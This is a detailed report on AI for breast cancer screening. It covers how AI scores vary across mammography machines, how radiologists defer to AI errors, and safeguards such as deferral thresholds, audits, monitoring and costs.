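In London and Grampian, the scores rose and the AI flagged too many women. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found the opposite problem in Switzerland. They ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023, taken on three models of machine:

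| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median AI score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median AI score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Flagged at a common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers found by radiologists | 62 | 20 | 33 |
| Missed by the AI at the common threshold | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Missed by the AI with a threshold for each machine | 4 | 2 | 8 |

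The AI missed more than a third of the cancers on the Philips machines and about one in 20 on the others. The radiologists found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women screened on the Philips machines than on the others, so differences between the women don't explain the low scores.

Giving each machine its own threshold helped only partly. Eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines still scored too low, so the AI seems to have been worse at recognising cancer on those images, as well as scoring them lower overall. With only 33 cancers, the exact size of the problem is uncertain. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which tends to make results look better than they would on new images.

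An executive at the AI's manufacturer told Blum and colleagues that most training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A shortage of Philips images is a plausible cause, though differences in how the machines process images could also contribute. The product was licensed for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference.

Nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from the maker's name. When Schurz and colleagues compared Philips and GE images using three AI systems, the Philips images tended to score higher. When they set the threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, false positives rose by between 63% and 442%. When they did the reverse, the AI systems detected 13% to 32% fewer cancers, and false positives fell by between 39% and 78%.

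A fall like that can be mistaken for an improvement. Suppose an AI flags 80 women with cancer and 320 healthy women in every 10,000. With the changes Schurz and colleagues measured for one of their systems (30% fewer cancers flagged and 78% fewer false positives), it would flag 56 women with cancer and 70 healthy women. Arbitrators would have far less work, and a larger share of the AI's flags would be correct, but the AI would miss 24 more cancers.

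### Why extra misses take so long to notice

When scores rise, the extra work appears almost immediately. In the London study, the AI typically finished reading a mammogram 18 minutes after it was taken, while the first human reading came after about two days. At the smaller service, the wrong threshold produced roughly 45 flags a week instead of 26. In routine use, arbitrators would have to deal with every flag and would soon complain.

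When the AI's scores fall, any extra cancers that both it and the human reader miss stay hidden until they cause symptoms or the next screen finds them. Interval cancers are also uncommon. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) gives a range of 0.8 to 3.0 per 1,000 women screened in programmes that invite them every two years.

A service that screens 20,000 women a year might normally find 160 cancers, with about 60 interval cancers appearing over the next three years. If a fault made the service miss one in ten of the cancers it used to find, it would miss 16 a year. If half of those women developed symptoms before their next screen, interval cancers would rise from 60 to 68. Chance alone can easily move a count of 60 by 15 in either direction, so even after three years the service would probably not notice. A national programme would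 have a much better chance of noticing because it could combine figures from many services, but it would still have to wait for the cancers to appear.

Complete data on interval cancers can become available well after the cancers are diagnosed. When Blum and colleagues published in August 2026, they had complete information only on interval cancers diagnosed within one year of the mammograms from 2022 and 2023.

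A programme that keeps a human reader for every image can learn of the AI's misses earlier. If the human flags a woman whom the AI has cleared, further tests can reveal the missed cancer within weeks. Several such cases from one type of machine would be a reason to investigate. This works only for cancers that the human still notices, and a service that finds three cancers a week will gather the evidence slowly. But the Swiss researchers could identify the 12 missed cancers on the Philips machines only because radiologists had found them in the same images.

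## Whether the remaining human still checks the AI

A radiologist can catch the AI's misses only by judging the images independently of it. That independence depends mostly on when the AI's result appears and what the radiologist can do after seeing it.

### When the human sees the AI's result

| What the human does | Example | If the AI misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads before seeing the AI's result | ScreenTrustCAD | The human is as likely to find it as without AI |
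| Reads with the AI's marks on screen | High-scoring images in MASAI | The human may find it, but the lack of a mark may discourage a search |
| Reads only what the AI has flagged | The AI method in AITIC | Nobody looks |

A radiologist who reads the images before seeing the AI's result can't be influenced by it, but may still miss the same cancers because they are hard to see. If the AI's marks are already on screen, they can influence the radiologist, which raises ρ, the correlation between their errors. A radiologist who sees only the images the AI flagged can catch false alarms but can't catch cancers in the images it didn't flag.

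Having radiologists read the images before they see the AI's result protects their judgment only if that judgment still counts afterwards. In ScreenTrustCAD, any case flagged by either radiologist went to a discussion, whatever the AI's result. PRAIM's safety net prompted radiologists to reconsider only images they had called normal, so it could lead them to add a suspicion but not to withdraw one. If readers may change their verdict in either direction after seeing the AI's, they can dismiss a cancer they had spotted.

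### Experiments with planted mistakes

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

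| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, radiologists at all three experience levels did about equally well, so experience made a difference mainly when the suggestions were wrong. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. But they had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of those 12 they would have rated correctly alone. A rating in the wrong category also counted as an error even if it would have led to the same recall decision.

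*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar online test with 92 radiologists and 15 mammograms. The radiologists rated each breast separately, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

The researchers also tried several remedies. Some radiologists could open a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which areas had influenced the AI, and some could also see a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. Others first watched a video about the AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both. None of this made a significant difference to their errors. However, the 92 people were split into seven groups, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Most of them had never used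 such software, and more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, whereas an English screening reader averages about 100 a week.

A newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and colleagues tested the effects of heatmaps and of seeing the AI's recommendation before deciding. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered recommendations before deciding and the other half afterward, when they could still revise their decisions.

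| | Followed the wrong advice when it came first | Dropped a correct rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36%) | 61 of 180 (34%) |
| With a heatmap | 32 of 180 (18%) | 31 of 180 (17%) |

These results show that radiologists who have already reached the right answer will often abandon it. A programme that recorded the first verdict and let it count would not have lost those 61 correct ratings. The results don't show which order is safer, because some of the 65 errors would probably have happened without any advice. But studies of older detection software, which Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues review, suggest that the order matters, since the software was more likely to mislead readers if its marks were on screen from the start.

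Heatmaps halved the errors in Milan but made no measurable difference in the online study. The heatmap session in Milan always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Altering the recommendations may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered AI, they could have shown readers that a recommendation was false. But when an AI really misses a tumour, its heatmap comes from the same network that failed to recognise it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

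### Where radiologists look when the AI is wrong

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues used real mistakes by a commercial AI instead of planted ones. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with it. Cameras tracked their eye movements.

The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Reading alone, the median reader found 71% of them, or about ten. With the AI, the median fell to 39%, or between five and six. Readers also paused to look at particular spots slightly less often in these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports that the researchers think readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area. That may partly explain the missed cancers,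 but a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems too small to account for losing nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

No group read the images twice without AI, so the readers' behavior may have changed between sessions for other reasons. But Hall reports that their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which a general change between sessions would not explain.

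The readers resisted the AI's false alarms much better. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. A low score next to a mark may have reassured readers about something that had looked suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had put three marks, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged this woman without AI, and only two did with it.

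An eye-tracking study from the previous year, with 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had cancer, looks more favourable to AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. The radiologists looked at the lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but looked directly at only 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) describes this as a more efficient search. It is more efficient when the AI marks the right place, but a cancer elsewhere in the breast is less likely to be seen. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one averaged results from an AI that was mostly right, while Taib and colleagues looked specifically at the AI's mistakes.

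### How a laboratory differs from a screening clinic

In Taib and colleagues' test, nearly one mammogram in four showed a cancer that the AI had missed. If one woman in 100 has cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a screening reader will see such a case about once in 1,000 mammograms.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, show how much the setting can matter. They took old screening mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer, and had three radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Because the mammograms came from a real programme, the researchers could also look up the original decisions:

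| After discussion between readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that many of the women had cancer and became more willing to flag them. This explanation is plausible, but the original readers were different people and had more information about the women.

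With the AI, readers missed 39 cancers they would otherwise have detected and detected 16 they would otherwise have missed, but false alarms fell from 124 to 53. The researchers distinguish two ways an AI can influence readers. It can pull their general threshold towards its own, which reduces either missed cancers or false alarms but increases the other, and may suit a programme. It can also lead them to accept particular mistakes, which is simply harmful. The net loss of 23 cancers probably reflects both.

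Individual readers changed a suspicious rating to a normal one 168 times, and in 57 of these cases the woman had cancer. They changed a normal rating to a suspicious one only six times. In 161 of the 168 cases, the reader had originally given the image the lowest suspicious rating. The AI therefore mostly changed readers' minds about faint signs, for which an independent second opinion is most useful.

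The laboratory percentages may be too high or too low for screening, so they should not be applied to it directly. Readers may be more willing to go along with the AI in an experiment, where mistakes harm nobody. But an AI that is often wrong in an experiment gives them a reason to distrust it, whereas readers in a clinic may trust an AI too much after it has worked well for years. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good AI may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

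### What a "low-risk" label does

Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common on mammograms of women with cancer as on those of healthy women. In a laboratory set where half the women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has an 83% chance of cancer. In ordinary screening, where about one in 100 has cancer, her chance is about 5%. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,800 of the images that PRAIM's AI tagged as normal. If the shadow were equally informative there, a woman with it would have about a one in 1,200 chance of cancer.

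A reader who trusts the AI's "normal" label has good reason to ignore a shadow on the mammogram. That decision is right for nearly every woman, but wrong for one who has a type of cancer the AI doesn't recognise.

Images with a low-risk label also give readers almost no practice at finding cancer. PRAIM's software could list the images tagged normal separately. Someone who read 5,000 of these a year would find less than one cancer a year.

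Reading times fit the idea that labels affect attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a median of 16 seconds for images tagged normal, 30 seconds for images without a classification and 99 seconds for those that triggered the safety net. But the researchers could not time readers who worked without the AI software, so the images tagged normal may have been easier to read. Radiologists still spent a long time on some of those images, since the average of 39 seconds was far above the median. The study's cancer counts don't settle whether the tag made readers less careful.

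Jessie Gommers, a lead author of the earlier eye-tracking study, thinks low scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). Reassurance can also replace a second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

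### Dismissing warnings that are right

Individual readers, like arbitrators, overrule many correct AI flags. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with the AI. Overall, 64% of their ratings were correct, compared with 73% of the AI's suggestions, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it, even though eight of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. In the eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, the AI alone also did better than the radiologists did with its help.

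The same readers can trust an AI too little when it flags a scan and too much when it doesn't, because its flags are much less reliable than its all-clears. Suppose an AI flags 650 of every 10,000 women, including 80 of the 100 who have cancer. About seven in eight flags are then false alarms, but only about one in 470 of the women it clears has cancer. Readers who work with it every day will learn to doubt its flags and to relax when it flags nothing. Both habits are reasonable on average, but doubting the flags leads readers to dismiss some cancers that the AI found, and relaxing leads them to miss some that they would have found alone.

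*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* suggests that second readers who can see the first reader's marks are better at rejecting false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Counting both human and AI first readers, they rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). When first opinions were equally wrong, the odds of second readers correcting them were about twice as high if they came from the AI, mainly because second readers rejected its false alarms. Telling second readers whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Readers who are more sceptical of the AI's marks don't necessarily search harder in areas it left unmarked.

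Reading times for AI flags are also hard to interpret. In the Scottish GEMINI study, senior readers spent no longer on about 90% of the cases flagged only by the AI than on a routine mammogram, and they spent less time on cases they dismissed than on those they recalled. They dismissed more than half after looking at earlier images. De Vries and colleagues take this as evidence that the readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. Most of the dismissals were probably right, but a quick dismissal could mean either that the reader recognised something harmless or that they had stopped taking the flags seriously.

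### What a higher detection rate can hide

Detection rose in both MASAI and PRAIM, where radiologists saw some of the AI's output. If automation bias were as strong in practice as in these laboratory experiments, one might expect detection to fall. Pesapane mentions a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rates closer to those of breast specialists. These results are good evidence that AI support helps readers find more cancers than it makes them miss.

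But total detection can rise even if readers become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer and the AI marks 900 of the cancers correctly. Its marks raise the share of these that a radiologist finds from 75% to 85%. For the 100 that it misses, the radiologist's success rate falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment:

| Cancers the radiologist finds | Marked by the AI (900) | Missed by the AI (100) | Total |
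|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 675 | 71 | 746 |
| With AI | 765 | 39 | 804 |

The total rises by 8%, although the radiologist finds 32 fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. A trial that reported only the total would show a clear and real success, but not this decline. If the radiologist had stayed fully alert to the AI's misses, the total would have been 836.

The benefit also depends on the AI continuing to work well. With these success rates, the radiologist finds fewer cancers with AI support than without it once the AI misses more than about 24% of them. If the AI missed 36% of the 1,000 cancers here, as the AI in Switzerland did on Philips machines at the common threshold, the radiologist, who is supposed to notice the AI's failures, would find about 684 with AI support and 736 without it.

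Even a large trial may not detect this weakening of the human check. Radiologists found about 262 cancers in MASAI's control group. If 13% of those would have scored below 10, as the Norwegian data suggest, that is about 34 cancers. If relying on the AI's scores made radiologists in the other group miss a third of such cancers, they would miss about 11. Chance alone can move the difference between the two groups' totals by nearly 50, so a loss of 11 would not be noticeable in the overall gain of 76.

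## Ways to keep an independent check

If a programme can't rely on the remaining radiologist to catch the AI's misses, it needs other ways to find them. The options differ in how much human reading they require and in whether they can find confident errors, which here are cancers that the AI scores far below the threshold.

| Safeguard | Human reading it requires | Can it find a confident miss? | Current use |
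|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides only when it is sure | Two people read the other images | No | Simulations on old images |
| A second AI from another maker | Arbitration of the extra flags | Sometimes | Comparisons on old images |
| People re-read a random sample of cleared images | One reading for each image in the sample | Yes, if the image is in the sample | Routine for human graders in English eye screening, proposed for AI |
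| Monitoring of flags and scores | None | Only if many images are affected | Tried in NHS studies |
| Follow-up of interval cancers | Review of the old images | Yes, but months or years later | Recommended in most breast screening guidelines |

### Letting the AI decide only when it is sure

The first of these methods is called deferral, because the AI defers to people on difficult images. In its simplest form it uses two thresholds:

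1. The AI gives the images a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is below the lower threshold, the AI clears the woman.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the AI flags her.
4. If the score falls in between, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this on old German mammograms. Vara, the maker of the AI, funded the study. These are the results for two screening sites whose images had played no part in developing the AI:

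| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Deferral, most images cleared | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, fewest images cleared | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI did worse than a radiologist, but at the main setting the two together did better than either alone. The AI was much more reliable at the extremes of its range, with an area under the curve of 0.982 on the images it decided, compared with 0.951 on all images.

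For the main setting, the researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in their tuning data scored above it, which means the AI would clear the other 3%. If the same share held at the two test sites, the AI would clear about 84 of the 2,793 cancers. The combination looks good because a single radiologist misses far more than that. But the dataset contained no interval cancers, so two radiologists had found every cancer in it. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use deferral to save even more work, but both would then skip the same images and nobody would see those 84 cancers.

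The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every AI decision. In clinical use, PRAIM's safety net used the upper threshold to trigger a warning that radiologists could reject.

Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to use the AI's result and when to defer to clinicians. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. In a hypothetical test on British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. CoDoC can find better thresholds than a person would choose by hand, but it doesn't examine the image, so it treats a healthy breast and an unrecognised tumour the same way if the AI scores both at 0.02.

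### Asking the AI how uncertain it is

In a newer approach, the AI estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, which is meant to show how far to trust the first estimate. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a study of this approach by Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They used 41,469 old Dutch examinations, choosing their thresholds on half of the women and testing them on the other half. If the uncertainty was low, the AI's decision was final, whether it was a recall or a normal result. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images.

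The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. Overall, the method detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and the recall rates were nearly the same. The method takes about 124 human readings per 100 women, more than the 100 needed when AI replaces the second reader, but 38 of those women have no human reader.

The researchers tried several measures of uncertainty and chose the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. For a probability p, entropy is usually defined as:

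H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The AI reports uncertainty as a separate number, but calculates it from the same network's scores. The uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 when the score is 50%, and falls to 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A tumour that the network mistakes for healthy tissue gets a very low score and therefore a very low uncertainty.

For example, the AI would have cleared a 52-year-old woman in the test half who turned out to have ductal carcinoma in situ. The first radiologist had seen nothing wrong, but the second had flagged suspicious calcifications, and arbitration led to a recall. The AI gave her a score of 30 with an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough for the result to count as certain. Two other women with cancer had scores of 40 and 44, but radiologists would have read their images because the uncertainties were higher, at 0.86 and 0.98.

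She was the only woman whose screen-detected cancer the method would have missed in this way. That is a good result, but the test half had only about 166 screen-detected cancers. At a rate of one in 166, a programme the size of England's would miss more than 100 cancers a year in this way, and the true number could be several times higher because the sample is so small.

Deferral also sends people the images they find hardest. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. That is a reason to have two people read those images.

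A system presented at the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has a radiologist read every image. Hall (2026) explains in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that the system sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain zones, and that radiologists should rely on their own judgement in the uncertain zone. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the three-zone system (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity did not differ significantly.

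These figures come from a set of mammograms with a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the women whom the radiologists cleared were free of cancer. In ordinary screening, about 99% would be free of cancer even if the radiologists cleared everyone. The researchers want larger reader studies and tests in real screening populations.

The zones may well reduce automation bias when the AI's confidence is low, but they could increase it when the AI misses a cancer with high confidence, because the radiologist sees the scan with a label marking the AI's negative result as reliable.

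### Adding an algorithm from another maker

A second AI can catch a cancer that the first confidently misses if it has learned to recognise something the first hasn't. People would need to look only at the extra images it flags. Its value depends on how often the two products miss the same cancers, which can't be worked out from their accuracy figures alone.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo* reports an early comparison of three commercial algorithms. At nearly equal specificities of about 96.6%, their sensitivities were 81.9%, 67.4% and 67.0%. The best one missed 18.1% of the cancers and the weakest missed 33.0%. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 6% of the cancers. If the weakest also missed every cancer that the best one missed, adding it would detect no more cancers. The published accuracy figures fit both possibilities.

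Two versions of the same product allow a direct count. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran an old and a new version of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The cancers that did not get the top score of 10 overlapped heavily:

| Cancers scoring below 10 | Old version | New version | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
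| Found at screening (737) | 95 | 48 | 37 | 6 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 110 | 111 | 87 | 61 |

The correlation, ρ, is about 0.5 in both rows, close to the earlier rough estimates for two human readers. Although the developer had changed the network's design and added training images from more clinics and makes of machine, the two versions still shared most of their misses. Products from different developers probably overlap less, but these counts don't show by how much.

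Even two different AI products leave many interval cancers undetected. Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues reviewed 208 interval cancers in *Performance of Two Deep Learning–based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection* (2025). In 45 of them (21.6%), at least one of two AI models had marked the right place on the earlier mammogram and radiologists could see at least minimal signs of cancer there.

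Adding an AI with a different task may help more. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 20,187 Swedish examinations. One, Transpara Risk, estimates a woman's risk over the next few years, and its developers trained it only on mammograms that radiologists had cleared. It ranked interval cancers better than the ordinary Transpara, with an area under the curve of 0.81 compared with 0.76. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the women without cancer, it flagged 49.8% of the interval cancers.

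Transpara Risk isn't an independent check, because it uses the ordinary Transpara score as one of its inputs. The women it flags may also have no visible abnormality, which would leave an arbitrator with nothing to judge. These women would need another test, such as an MRI scan, and offering one to 10% of women would be expensive.

*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* found that combining the best algorithms with one radiologist's assessment raised specificity. But if a programme averages the scores of two AIs, a low score from one can cancel out a correct warning from the other. Either AI should be able to send a case to arbitration, so that it can catch a case that the other confidently misses. At 96.6% specificity, a second AI could add up to about 3,400 false alarms per 100,000 women. If each arbitration takes as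 long as five ordinary readings, the extra arbitrations would use up about a sixth of the time saved by replacing the second reader.

A new machine can also mislead several products at once, as the Swedish comparison of Philips and GE images showed for three AI systems.

### Re-reading a sample of the cleared images

People can also check the AI by reading a random sample of the images it has cleared. The sample has to be random because the AI's confident errors are scattered among its lowest scores, and nothing distinguishes them from correct results. Reading only the images that scored just below the threshold would find more cancers per reading but would miss these errors.

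Suppose the AI misses a cancer in a fraction p of the images it clears. The chance that a random sample of n images contains no missed cancer is (1 − p)ⁿ. If people re-read n images and find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Images re-read, with no cancer found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Time at 25 seconds each |
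|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 21 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 208 hours |

A small test can leave wide uncertainty about how many cancers an AI would dismiss. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI trained to avoid giving cancers the scores at which it would dismiss an image, and tested on 4,797 Canadian cases. At the strictest setting it dismissed about 950 cases, including one cancer, judging from the published figures. The 99% upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed cases was 0.70%, or 7 per 1,000. England's whole breast programme finds 9 cancers per 1,000 women, so that limit is far too high to justify leaving images unread.

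People who re-read 30,000 cleared images would almost certainly find some cancers, about five at PRAIM's rate of one cancer in 5,800 images tagged normal. If they found five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 18,500. The audit would therefore give a rough estimate of how often the AI misses cancers, but it could easily fail to detect a doubling of that rate.

The audit would also cause false alarms. At PRAIM's recall rate for images tagged normal, re-reading 30,000 of them would lead to about 350 recalls to find those five cancers.

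Few services could re-read 30,000 AI-cleared screens alone. Suppose a service screens 20,000 women a year, the AI clears 60% of them, and people re-read a tenth of those. That gives 1,200 a year, so reaching 30,000 would take 25 years. Across England, 30,000 would be just over 2% of the images cleared in one year. But a national average can hide a fault on one make of machine, and each make would need its own sample of 30,000 for an equally strict limit.

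Checking a sample also protects only the people in it. With the 10% sample proposed for English eye screening, nine out of ten missed cases would get no second reading. The sample would mainly measure the AI's accuracy.

The calculation above assumes that re-readers notice every missed cancer. If they notice only a share s of them, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × s). In Taib and colleagues' experiment, experienced readers who read alone found 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed. At that share, ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 42,000 re-reads. If re-readers found only 40%, it would take 75,000.

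Readers in an audit could do worse than those in an experiment, especially if they know that the AI has already cleared every image. A programme could mix the audit sample into ordinary reading lists, along with some images of known cancers to measure how many of those cancers the readers catch. Audits may also become less reliable if radiologists lose reading skill as AI takes over more of the work.

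Re-reading won't reveal cancers that people can't see, such as most of the low-scoring interval cancers in the Norwegian tomosynthesis study. Programmes therefore also need to follow up interval cancers and look up the score the AI gave each woman.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations in Norway. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year, so it would have about 450 interval cancers to review from each year of screening. A 15% rise would probably be noticeable, but only after the two-year wait for the cancers to appear.

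### Watching for changes after installation

Automatic monitoring needs no extra human readings and can detect a fault that affects many images. The simplest kind raises an alarm when the AI flags too many women. Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with the human first reader, which helps because a change in the women attending should affect both. They recommend tracking results over rolling windows of several lengths, with enough cases in each to be informative.

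The alarm also needs a lower limit, because an AI that starts missing cancers usually flags fewer women. Tracking all the scores on each machine may be even faster, because every woman gets a score but only about one in 15 is flagged. In Switzerland, the median score was 10 on Siemens machines and 3 on Philips ones, a gap large enough to show up in perhaps a few dozen mammograms. Neither method can find a rare type of cancer that the AI has never recognised, because missing it doesn't change the usual pattern of scores.

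The programme can test each new version of the AI on stored images with known outcomes before relying on it. This is worth doing even if the new version is better on average, because it may score some cancers lower than the old one did. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, 58 screen-detected cancers rose to the top score and 11 fell from it. Among interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 fell from it.

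Three of the 11 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Ten were invasive, and six of those were of the most aggressive grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers found at screening. With only ten cases, this difference could be chance. Under MASAI's reading rules, all 11 would have had one human reader instead of two.

The stored set has to be large to reveal such losses. The new version no longer gave the top score to 1.5% of the screen-detected cancers, so a stored set with 100 cancers would have about a one in five chance of including none of the affected cases.

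Stored images predate a machine software upgrade like those in Grampian, so they can't show its effect. The programme needs new images from the upgraded machine, which two people could read until the AI's scores look normal or the developer has set a new threshold. A new threshold also requires no extra readings, but it can't fully restore an AI that has become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as the Philips results in Switzerland showed.

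The NHS studies in London and Grampian tried recall monitoring and threshold changes, but common standards are still at an early stage. Solveig Hofvind, a Norwegian screening researcher, says in RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads* that her group plans to use its data to establish guidelines for validation and quality assurance.

### Going back to two human readers

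An alarm is useful only if the programme can act on it. Services already need human second readers for images that the AI can't process, and these readers could also take on all the images from a machine or site while someone investigates a fault.

For a service that screens 20,000 women a year, going back to two readers would add about 385 readings a week, or less than three hours at 25 seconds each. Organising the change may be harder. Eight of the nine services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still used paper to manage reading, and staff saw it as an important check that each woman got the right result. An AI can't use paper forms, so a fully digital service would need another way to check this.

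A programme also has to keep enough qualified readers. England requires each reader to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At that minimum, double reading of 2.15 million women provides enough work for up to 860 readers, but using AI as the second reader would reduce that to about 430. An audit of 30,000 cleared images would add enough work for six more.

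## Costs, rules and liability

A programme would have to pay for audits, monitoring and a reserve of trained readers out of whatever the AI saves. Estimates of that saving depend heavily on the assumed cost of a human reading, which usually takes less than a minute.

### The economic case for removing both readers

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated the lives of 100,000 women whom the NHS invites to breast screening from the age of 50. They compared the four ways of reading from the Stockholm trial ScreenTrustCAD. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The last two columns are totals for the 100,000 women:

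| Who reads | Cost per woman | QALYs per woman | Cancers found at screening | Deaths from breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | – | – | 4,621 | 1,545 |
| One human plus AI | −£31 | +0.00019 | 4,840 | 1,506 |
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | 4,698 | 1,535 |
| Two humans plus AI | +£73 | +0.00023 | 4,860 | 1,491 |

At a value of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), AI alone ranked first and one human plus AI second. Two humans plus AI gave the largest health gain but ranked last, behind current practice, because each extra QALY cost about £317,000.

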